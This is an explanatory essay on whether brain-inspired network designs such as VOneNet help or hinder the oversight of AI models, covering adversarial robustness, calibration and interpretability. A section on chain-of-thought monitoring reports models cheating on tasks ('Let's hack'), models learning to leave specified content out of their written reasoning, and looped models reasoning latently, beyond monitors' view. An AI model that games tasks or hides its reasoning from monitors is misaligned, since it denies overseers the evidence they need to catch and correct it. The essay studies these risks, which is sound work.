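# Do brain-inspired architectures make AI models easier or harder to oversee?

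## What overseeing a model requires and what is borrowed from the brain

A brain-inspired architecture is an artificial neural network whose designers took part of its structure from the nervous system. Some image classifiers have a first layer modelled on the visual cortex. Other networks have connections that loop back, or layers that predict one another's activity. Each such feature is an architectural prior, an assumption that engineers build into a network's structure before training. To oversee an AI model, people must be able to find out what it is doing and why, know when to trust it, and correct it.

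Brain-like structure could make a model easier or harder to oversee. Animals cope with unfamiliar scenes far better than image classifiers do, and people are not fooled by the invisible pixel changes that can make a classifier label a dog as a kitchen appliance. If this robustness comes from the wiring of the cortex, copying the wiring might produce models that fail less often and in less bizarre ways. But nobody can read a brain's reasoning, so a more brain-like network could be harder to interpret even if it is more robust. Neuroscientists have studied the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual processing in the cortex begins, for more than seventy years, and it is one of the best-understood areas of the brain. Yet *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Bruno Olshausen and David Field that 85% of what V1 does remains unexplained.

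### Three borrowed designs

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. In an ordinary image classifier, information runs one way, from the pixels to the label. Most such classifiers are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small filters across the whole image and then pool neighbouring responses. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) likens even this standard design to the visual cortex, comparing the filters to its "simple cells" and the pooling to its "complex cells". "Brain-inspired" is therefore a matter of degree, and the interesting designs add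 something the standard network lacks.

One such addition is a front end, a first processing stage built to imitate early vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that fire for a bar or edge at a particular angle. Simple cells respond only when the edge is in the right place, while complex cells still respond if it shifts somewhat. A convolutional network usually learns edge filters during training, but nothing in that training pushes the filters to match those in the cortex. The image classifier VOneNet instead has a first stage that was fixed before training, based on what neuroscientists know about the primary visual cortex (V1).

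Recurrence is borrowed from the anatomy of the visual cortex, where connections run forward, sideways within an area, and backwards from later areas to earlier ones. Mumuni and Mumuni attribute part of the cortex's power to the sideways and backward connections. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it applies the same weights more than once. The number of layers therefore doesn't fix the amount of processing, and the network can run for extra rounds on a difficult image.

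Predictive coding is based on a subtler finding. Many neurons in the visual cortex that respond strongly to a short line respond less when the line extends beyond the part of the scene they are sensitive to. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that later areas send predictions back to earlier areas, which send forward only the errors in those predictions. A long line is more predictable than a short one, so there is less error to send. In an artificial predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of another, and the network adjusts its state to reduce the prediction errors. Rao and Ballard's account of the cortex is more contested than the existence of edge-sensitive cells, because simple inhibition between neighbouring neurons can also produce the weaker response.

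### Four things to measure

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. To compare architectures, though, researchers need properties of the model that they can test. The main ones are robustness, interpretability, calibration and controllability.

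Unlike the other requirements, robustness is better thought of as a precondition for oversight than as part of it. Mineault and colleagues use a 2018 DeepMind framework that lists robustness separately from "assurance", which includes oversight. People who cannot tell which inputs will make a model fail do not know when to trust it. But a model can resist every known attack while its workings remain completely opaque, so a gain in robustness should not be counted as a gain in transparency.

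Researchers test robustness in two main ways. One is to apply common corruptions, which are ordinary image damage such as noise, blur or fog, and measure how far accuracy falls. The other is to mount an adversarial attack, a small change to the input computed to make the model err. In an example from Mineault and colleagues, a standard classifier, ResNet-50, confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after an alteration too slight for people to see.

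The workhorse among these attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. PGD holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. In its most common form, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, f the network and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The attack ignores the gradient's size and moves every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss. Mineault and colleagues ran ten such steps against networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.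 They set ε = 8/255, so no pixel could change by more than 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The robustness score is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

Such a score is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. Qin, Wang and colleagues note in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that stronger attacks, tailored to particular defences, have broken many defences that once looked sound. Brain-inspired networks need particular care because random noise inside a network, or many passes through the same layers, can make the gradient unreliable, and PGD then fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

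Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the model's answers into K buckets by confidence and compare, within each bucket, the average confidence with the fraction of correct answers:

ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Bₖ is the set of answers in bucket k, N is the total number of answers, acc is the accuracy and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right. The gap is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15, and if those are all its answers, the ECE is 0.15. If it also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and gets 180 right, that bucket has no gap, and the ECE falls to (100/400) × 0.15 = 0.0375, even though the model is just as overconfident on its 90% answers. A low ECE can therefore hide a large gap in one bucket, and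 the high-confidence bucket is often the one people act on.

Some evidence suggests that robustness and calibration are related. Qin and colleagues found the smallest change to each test image that would flip a classifier's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest to attack. On three standard image collections, the classifiers were overconfident in every group, generally most so on the easiest images to attack. On the hardest, the calibration error was close to zero. ImageNet, the largest collection, was a partial exception because classifiers were relatively well calibrated on its most easily attacked images. These results compare images within one network, so they do not show that a network that is more robust overall will also be better calibrated, and each new architecture needs to be tested separately.

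Interpretability is how far people can work out what happens inside the network. The simplest test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers delete a component, or copy internal activity from one input into the processing of another, and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Interpreting a language model is difficult because most of its units respond to several unrelated concepts. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units have a single clear meaning.

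According to the same roadmap, a network is much easier to read than a brain. An AI researcher can inspect every weight, record all activity without noise and rerun the experiment at will, none of which is possible in a mammal. Brains may have one advantage, which is that neurons with similar roles often sit close together. Neuroscientists also have good mathematical tools for recurrent systems, but these tools have had little use on standard language models because those models are not recurrent in the relevant sense. A brain-like network is therefore easier to study than a brain whatever its design, so it is fairer to compare it with an ordinary network.

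Controllability is people's ability to change or limit a model's behaviour predictably. Researchers test it by intervening on the model and checking whether the target behaviour changed and whether anything else did. One well-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature. Removing a behaviour can be harder than adding one, because language models often have redundant mechanisms for the same behaviour, and it may persist after the units involved are deleted. No measure of controllability is as widely used as ECE, so results are hard to compare across architectures.

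### Reasoning that people can read

Unlike an image classifier, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a hard question, and overseers can read them. This text is its chain of thought (CoT), which it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads the text and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action or look more closely. This works surprisingly often. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on their tasks.

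Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text might be informative. The first is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. The second, stronger reason is architectural. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which every token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. The written text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through it. Even so, the incriminating part of the reasoning may not appear in the text, the words may not keep their ordinary meaning, and some harmful acts take little reasoning.

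CoT monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what drove the model's answer or action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" alone more broadly, to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two components from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps someone would need to reach the same answer. The grader is a language model, and it scores only correct answers to hard problems, because the written steps for an easy problem may be a rationalization written after the model reached its answer. Five reasoning models from 2025 all scored above 95% on both components.

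Those scores describe models that had no reason to hide anything, and they are already old. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI team including Pachocki, tracks two of them. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. CoT control is a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. The team found that some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can raise CoT control. It considers both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

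OpenAI calls CoT control "CoT controllability", which is easy to confuse with controllability by people. Oversight improves when developers can reliably switch off a behaviour, but it gets harder when a model can reliably keep a topic out of its chain of thought, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought then has less evidence. Researchers measure CoT control by giving the model an instruction, and following instructions looks like a virtue, but the instruction stands in for any reason a model might have to conceal something. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of AISI's results, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggle to keep doing so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often models do this without being asked.

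### The case for copying the brain, and what would prove it

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues gives the fullest argument that neuroscience can make AI safer. It observes that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they handle novelty, explore without constant disaster and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and on how it learns, so engineers might be able to transfer some of them to AI. In perception, for example, many features of an image predict its label in the training data but stop doing so after a small change, and far fewer remain predictive. An ordinary network uses whichever features predict best in training. Evolution, through a very large search, selected visual systems that rely on the more reliable features.

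The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on attacked images. This helps, but according to the roadmap, the most robust classifiers for small images had by 2024 taken about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still fell short of people. An architecture that made networks robust with less training would be useful.

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues propose copying selected properties of the brain, such as robust perception, because a naive copy would also reproduce the human tendencies to wage war, favour one's own group and fall for manipulation. They warn that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase risk, and they acknowledge that they have no theory of why brain-derived training makes networks more robust. Architecture is a fairly small part of their programme, much of which concerns recording from brains, simulating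 them, and developing methods for interpreting networks. Mumuni and Mumuni are more enthusiastic about brain-like structure, but they concede that such networks are less accurate overall than conventional ones.

In one experiment the roadmap reviews, researchers trained a classifier to match the responses of about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1, and its accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5% over the baseline. Gains like that are common in this literature, but the baseline is usually an ordinary network that nobody had tried to make robust.

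A simulation by Mineault and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They adversarially trained a small network as a stand-in for the brain, then trained other networks to imitate its internal activity as well as its answers. With the least training data, networks that imitated only the answers were 45% accurate under attack, and those that also imitated the internal activity were 62% accurate. Direct adversarial training, the best existing defence, reached 68%, and adding the imitation to it gained at most one further percentage point. In a further simulation, on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as noise was added to the activity that the networks were to imitate, and recordings from real neurons are noisy.

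Comparing a method with a strong alternative shows whether it is worth using. Showing that the brain-inspired part causes the benefit requires a matched control, a model with the same size, compute and training but without that part. For example, a network with a V1-like front end might resist attacks better than one without because the front end resembles V1, or because it blurs the image slightly. Some studies suggest that relying on coarse detail provides some robustness by itself. A control whose first layer blurs the image equally but isn't modeled on the brain would distinguish between these explanations.

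A looped transformer is a language model that runs some or all of its layers several times for each token. Whether such models count as brain-inspired is arguable. Like the cortex, they are recurrent, but engineers built them largely for efficiency, since reusing layers allows more computation without more weights to store. Studying them can therefore show how recurrence affects oversight, but not whether fidelity to the brain helps. If they turned out to be hard to oversee, that would not show that a faithful model of the primary visual cortex (V1) is too.

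Loops matter to oversight because they carry results from late layers back to early ones without writing anything down. This removes part of the reason that long reasoning has to appear in the text when layers run only one way. The intermediate steps can stay in internal vectors of numbers, which is called latent reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The issue is no longer confined to small research models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

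Matched controls are hard to choose for a model that reuses its layers, because an ordinary model of the same size does less computation. A model that runs ten layers four times stores the weights of a ten-layer network but does roughly the computation of a forty-layer one. If its written reasoning is less informative than that of an ordinary ten-layer model, the cause may be the loop or just the extra computation. Telling these apart requires comparing it with an ordinary forty-layer model as well.

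## VOneNet: a fixed model of the visual cortex as the first layer

In their 2020 paper *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of several standard image classifiers with a mathematical model of the primary visual cortex (V1). They named the model the VOneBlock and the combined network a VOneNet. The VOneBlock stays fixed while the rest of the network is trained.

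The VOneNet researchers had reason to expect that a V1-like first layer would improve robustness. They had measured how well the internal activity of 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1). Networks that predicted the neurons better tended to keep more of their accuracy under weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Leaving out three adversarially trained networks lowered the correlation to 0.73. Some third factor could still make a network both V1-like and robust, so a better test is to add a model of V1 to a network and compare it with the same network without one.

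### Inside the VOneBlock

The block begins with a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. It responds strongly wherever the image contains stripes, or an edge, of matching width and angle. In its usual form, the filter's weight at position (x, y) is

G(x, y) = exp( −x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ² ) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

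The cosine produces the stripes. Their angle is θ, their spatial frequency (the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field) is f, and the phase φ determines where the light and dark bands fall. The exponential makes the stripes fade, with σₓ setting the width of this window across the stripes and σᵧ its length along them. The filter contains several stripes when σₓ is large compared with one stripe cycle, and is little more than an edge detector when σₓ is small.

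An ordinary network learns its first-layer weights. For the VOneBlock, Dapello and colleagues drew each filter's angle, frequency and size at random from distributions that neurophysiologists had measured in primate V1, then froze the filters. Together, the filters have roughly the same mix of frequencies and sizes as the neurons in monkey V1, though no single filter copies a particular neuron. Each filter reads only one of the image's three colour channels.

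The block has 512 channels, of which 256 imitate simple cells and 256 imitate complex cells. A simple-cell channel keeps the filter's positive responses and sets the negative ones to zero:

s = max(0, G_φ ∗ I)

Here I is the image and ∗ means sliding the filter across it. A complex-cell channel uses a pair of filters that are identical except that the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Apart from a constant factor, it computes

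c = √( (G_φ ∗ I)² + (G_{φ+π/2} ∗ I)² )

When a striped pattern moves slightly, one filter's response falls as the other's rises, and c stays about the same. The channel therefore responds to a pattern's angle and width but is not very sensitive to its exact position. Hubel and Wiesel found the same behavior in complex cells.

Next comes noise. A real neuron that receives the same image twice does not fire the same number of spikes. In V1 the variance of the spike count is about equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process. The VOneBlock rescales its responses to match the average spike count of V1 neurons in a 25-millisecond window and then adds random noise with the same property:

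r̃ = r + √r · ε

where r is the response in spikes and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, for which the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57. So the noise in a typical unit is larger than the signal. It stays on both in training and in use, and the same photograph produces slightly different activity every time.

Finally, a trainable bottleneck mixes the 512 channels at each position into the smaller number the next stage takes as input, which is 64 for ResNet-50. The rest of the network is ordinary.

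### Large gains against weak attacks

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, one that had undergone adversarial training, and one trained on both images with adversarial noise and images repainted in different styles. This last kind of training was then the best defence against common corruptions. The figures are percentages of ImageNet test images classified correctly.

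| Network | Clean images | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| VOneNet (VOneBlock + ResNet-50) | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| ResNet-50, noise and style training | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

Averaged over attacks and corruptions, VOneNet had the highest accuracy, 45.6%, which is 18 points above the ordinary network and about 3 above adversarial training. Almost all of the gain over the ordinary network came from attacks, where accuracy rose by nearly 35 points, compared with 1.2 points on common corruptions. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.9 points, much less than the 13 points lost with adversarial training, and VOneNet needed no extra training. The VOneBlock also made two other networks, AlexNet and CORnet-S, more robust to attack.

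The team removed or altered one part of the block at a time and retrained the network to find out which parts were responsible. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the full VOneNet.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Under attack | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No fine-detail filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
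| No coarse filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

VOneNet's improvement in accuracy under attack depends mostly on its noise. Without the noise, accuracy would be about 20.5%, only four points above an ordinary ResNet-50. But the noise helps much more when combined with VOneNet's filters. Adding the same V1-like noise to the first stage of a plain ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's improvement.

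These results also weaken the argument that led to VOneNet. The network predicts the responses of V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, but its robustness differs greatly. The measure of resemblance used in the original correlation therefore does not capture what the noise contributes. Drawing the filters from a uniform distribution instead of the distribution measured in monkeys also made little difference, at least in this experiment.

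### How noise can inflate a robustness score

A defence that depends on noise needs a careful test, because noise can make projected gradient descent (PGD) fail even when the network is easy to fool. The gradient that guides the attack changes with every random draw. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages +1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 2. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so it moves the pixel the wrong way in nearly a third of its steps, and many steps cancel out. The attack can then end without finding an image that fools the network, even though one exists within the permitted limit, and the test overstates the network's robustness.

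The remedy is to run the network k times at each step, with different noise, and average the gradients:

g = (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(x, nᵢ), y )

Here nᵢ is the i-th draw of the noise, and the other symbols are as in the PGD formula. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation in the example from 2 to 2/√10 ≈ 0.63, and the sign is then wrong only about 6% of the time. An attacker cannot know which noise the network will draw next, so the best strategy is to raise the error averaged over all possible draws, and the averaged gradient estimates the direction that does this.

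Dapello and colleagues took this precaution by averaging ten draws at every step. They also checked that the attack got stronger with more steps, and that accuracy fell to zero as the permitted change grew. Neither would be expected if the noise had simply hidden the gradient. In a later replication, *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) raised the number of draws from 10 to 64, and the accuracy of their version of VOneNet fell only marginally. Using more than about 32 steps also made little difference.

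In another experiment, the 2020 team trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off during both the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, so that part of the benefit was real. Training with noise had evidently pushed the later layers to rely on features that are harder to disturb.

Averaging does not help, however, if the attack is too small to begin with. In the 2020 experiments, for attacks that limit each pixel separately, the limit ranged from a quarter of a brightness level to one full level (1/255). Piper and colleagues tested a wider range. Their VOneNet classified 62.6% of images correctly when each pixel could change by a quarter of a level, 30.4% at one level, 1.2% at four levels and none at sixteen. An ordinary ResNet-50 was already down to 0.4% at one level, so the VOneBlock does make accuracy fall more slowly as attacks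 get stronger. VOneNet had nearly tied with adversarial training in 2020, but across twelve attacks of widely varying strength it averaged 26.1%, against 31.3% for an adversarially trained network.

### The wavelet comparison

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether the monkey data were needed. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 levels, the usual limit for that dataset. They placed a simple, shallow network after the VOneBlock. Like the 2020 team, they averaged ten draws of the noise at each step of PGD, so a failure to average does not explain the difference in results.

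Their alternative front end was the wavelet scattering transform, a technique from signal processing. Wavelets are waves confined to a small region. The transform applies them at several scales and angles, takes the magnitude of each response, then applies wavelets again to those magnitudes. It outputs the results of each round, averaged over a neighbourhood. None of its settings come from brain recordings. Su and Kempe then added uniform noise, which has the same strength in every unit, and tuned only that strength. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

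| Front end or training | Clean images | PGD, 8 levels | AutoAttack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with V1-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Fixed random filters with V1-like noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Wavelets with weak uniform noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets with stronger uniform noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial training, no special front end | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

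Under PGD, the VOneBlock's 9.5% accuracy is slightly worse than random guessing, which would get 10% with ten classes. With weak noise, the wavelet layer had only about two points less clean accuracy than the VOneBlock and more than twice its accuracy under attack. Adversarial training was still better than either.

The last column shows how noise can make a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks that should be at least as hard to resist as plain PGD. Accuracy does fall for the adversarially trained network, from 31.5% under PGD to 26.2% under AutoAttack, but it rises for every noisy network in the table. In one extreme case, a VOneBlock with strong uniform noise scored 0.01% under PGD and 7.2% under AutoAttack. PGD had already shown that nearly every image could be successfully attacked, so the higher score must reflect a failure of AutoAttack,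 probably because of the noise. Su and Kempe used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients, but that evidently wasn't enough. Someone who read only that column would conclude that the VOneBlock matches adversarial training. When attacks disagree, the lowest accuracy is the best estimate, though it is still only an upper limit on the true robustness.

The wavelet layer is more like V1 than the paper's title suggests. It applies filters at several angles and takes the magnitude of the response, which is very close to what a complex cell does in the VOneBlock. So the comparison counts against the need for monkey data more than against V1-style processing in general. The fixed random filters support this reading, because they gave almost no protection against PGD attacks even with the same V1-like noise, which suggests that the structure of the filters matters.

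The comparison was also uneven in some respects. The wavelet layer reduced each image to an 8 × 8 grid, while the VOneBlock kept a 32 × 32 grid, and the extra averaging may have removed small perturbations. The type of noise also mattered, as accuracy under PGD fell to 4.1% when Su and Kempe gave the wavelet layer noise that grew with the response, as it does in neurons. They also report using the VOneBlock's default settings, which its designers had chosen for photographs 224 pixels wide, on images only 32 pixels wide. A better-adjusted VOneBlock might have scored higher, though the collapse at four levels on full-size ImageNet photographs suggests that it would still have been weak at this strength.

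Gabor filters had improved robustness before anyone based their settings on monkey data. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes learning the filters' settings during training, with a penalty on how sharply a layer's output could change. It reports improvements of almost 18% on certain networks when pixels were changed by up to 8 levels.

### Does the filter bank have to match a monkey's?

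The best evidence that it does comes from *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023). The paper compares two VOneNets that differed only in how their filter properties were chosen. One drew the properties from the V1 recordings, including the tendency for a filter's size and frequency to vary together. The other drew each property independently and uniformly from the same range. Both had 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels and no noise, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the monkey data.

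The test used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with 15 kinds of common corruption. Averaged over the corruptions, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 22.1% of images correctly, the uniform version 21.8% and the V1-matched version 23.9%, so V1-like filters without the V1 distribution gave no overall benefit on corruptions. The matched version beat the uniform one on every corruption and on clean images (56.6% against 55.7%), but the ordinary network was best on clean images, with 57.7%.

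The mixture may matter because it changes which filters most influence later layers. Filters with the same properties responded in much the same way in both networks, and training gave them similar weights. But the uniform bank contained many small filters tuned to very fine detail, which respond strongly and had an outsized influence on later layers. The V1 distribution has few of these, so somewhat larger filters tuned to slightly coarser patterns have more influence.

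The word "necessary" in the title is too strong. The advantage is about two percentage points on one set of small images, and Barbulescu and colleagues measured only common corruptions. The wavelet comparison tested deliberate attacks, so the two results do not contradict each other. There is some tension with the 2020 ablation, in which the same change to the filter bank lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on corruptions and not at all under attack. That network included noise and used larger images, and either could explain the difference. Tiago Marques helped to design the VOneBlock and is a co-author of this study and of the later extensions of VOneNet, so Su and Kempe provide the main outside check.

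Adding more biological detail is another way to test its value. Before visual signals reach V1, they pass through the retina and a relay station in the thalamus. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a fixed model of these stages in front of the network. The model begins with light adaptation, which subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides the result by that average, leaving only relative differences. It then applies filters with a positive centre and a negative surround, which respond to spots and edges and ignore uniform areas. One of its two pathways also divides each response by the local contrast, which makes responses to strong and weak patterns more similar.

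On Tiny ImageNet, again without noise, these early stages alone improved a ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted images by 12.7% in relative terms, while a VOneBlock alone improved it by 10.3%. The combination, named EVNet, improved it by 18.1%, from about 22% to 26%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. With VGG16 in place of ResNet-18, the VOneBlock alone gained only 2.8%, the early stages 13.7% and the combination 20.7%. Piper and colleagues did not test this version against adversarial attacks.

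They did so in 2025, with a revised EVNet that included noise and was trained on full-size ImageNet. These results are again percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over three training runs of each network.

| Network | Clean images | Under attack | Common corruptions | Weather corruptions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 8.3 | 38.8 | 36.1 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
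| EVNet | 70.4 | 28.3 | 41.9 | 30.6 |

EVNet improved on VOneNet by only 2.2 points under adversarial attack and 1.5 points on corrupted images, and it lost another 2.5 points on clean images. In snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, each added biological component made the network less accurate. Someone who deployed a VOneNet in a vehicle because of its better average would get a classifier less reliable in bad weather than the one it replaced.

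EVNet keeps most of its robustness without the VOneBlock, its model of V1, as long as the earlier stages are there. When Piper and colleagues removed the block and kept only the retina and thalamus stages with their noise, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 42.7% on corrupted images and by about a point on clean images. Accuracy under a reduced set of weaker attacks fell from 53.8% to 51.8%. Resemblance to human vision also didn't predict robustness. People mostly recognise objects by shape, whereas standard networks rely heavily on texture, so a network is more human-like if it answers "cat" when shown a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. Removing the pathway that carries colour and fine detail raised EVNet's share of shape-based answers from 49% to 78%, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points and made the network less robust overall.

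A stronger baseline is PRIME, which trains a network on randomly distorted images. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6%, a much larger gain than any of these front ends achieved, and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. Adding a VOneBlock to PRIME raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than a point, to 53.4%, but doubled accuracy against the attacks, from 14.3% to 28.7%. Better training data therefore accounts for nearly all the improvement on ordinary image damage, and the case for the VOneBlock rests on attacks that change pixels by only about one level.

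Piper and colleagues also tried EVNet's front end on EfficientNet-B0, which is smaller and more highly tuned than ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 20.9% to 45.6% under the weaker attacks but fell from 68.1% to 61.4% on clean images. They suggest that a design optimised for standard images adapts less well to unfamiliar input. CORnet-Z, a small network itself modelled on the visual system, lost more accuracy on clean images, dropping from 53.2% to 44.7%. All three of their back ends are convolutional, so these results don't show how the front end would affect transformers, which are now widely used in computer vision.

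More recent research suggests that V1 may not be the most useful part of the visual system to copy. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks with no special first layer that learned both to classify images and to match the activity of one of seven areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to V1. Matching to random signals, or to brain activity recorded for different pictures, did not produce the same benefit.

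Shao and colleagues used these networks to test whether brain-like vision is robust merely because it ignores fine detail. The more robust networks relied more on coarse patterns and on a band of medium-sized ones. The team then trained ordinary networks to rely on these patterns directly. Relying on medium-sized patterns did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Training networks to rely on coarse patterns helped modestly, even though it shifted their reliance much further than brain matching had. Ignoring fine detail is therefore a poor explanation for the benefit of matching higher visual areas. It remains a possible explanation for part of VOneNet's benefit, since the team did not test the VOneBlock.

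### What a fixed first layer tells an inspector

A VOneBlock is easier to understand than a learned first layer. Every channel has a known angle, frequency, size, colour and cell type, so an inspector can calculate its response to any image, apart from the noise. Training cannot change the filters, even if the data has accidental flaws or someone has tampered with it. The filters also limit what the rest of the network can use. In the original block, the finest ones respond best to stripes that repeat about every five pixels, so an inspector knows without testing that much finer detail reaches the later layers only weakly.

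Barbulescu and colleagues used this documentation to trace the difference between their two networks to particular kinds of filter. For each group of filters, they multiplied the number of channels by their average response and by the average size of the trained weights that carry the signal onward. The product roughly measures how much the group influences the next stage. With a learned first layer, researchers would have to work out what each channel responds to before doing this analysis.

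The tracing stops at the bottleneck, though. A ResNet-50 has some fifty layers, and the VOneBlock replaces only the first. The later layers combine edges into textures, parts and finally labels, and training shapes them as it does in any other network. Knowing that a classifier received a strong vertical edge does not explain why it labelled the object a microwave. The 2020 experiment with the noise switched off showed that most of the robustness gain came from what the later layers had learned, which nobody can work out from the filter formula. Piper and colleagues write that simulating early vision improves "transparency, and interpretability", but their experiments measure accuracy and resemblance to primate vision, not whether people can explain the network's decisions any better.

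The noise makes failures slightly harder to investigate, because the same image can get a different label on a second run. Reproducing an error exactly therefore requires a record of the random draws. But repeated runs might also help warn of errors, if the answers vary more on images that the network is likely to get wrong. Piper and colleagues ran EVNet several times on each image and averaged the outputs, which slightly improved accuracy, but they did not examine whether disagreement between runs predicts errors.

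This line of work offers little evidence on calibration. Dapello, Barbulescu, Piper and their colleagues report their main results as accuracies and comparisons with V1, without an expected calibration error. Robustness can't stand in for calibration, because the link Qin and colleagues found between the two holds across images within one network, not across networks with different front ends. The gap matters because VOneNet's accuracy falls in fog. If its confidence falls too, people can tell when to stop relying on it, but if its confidence stays high, the front end has made the classifier more dangerous in fog than an ordinary one, despite its better average score.

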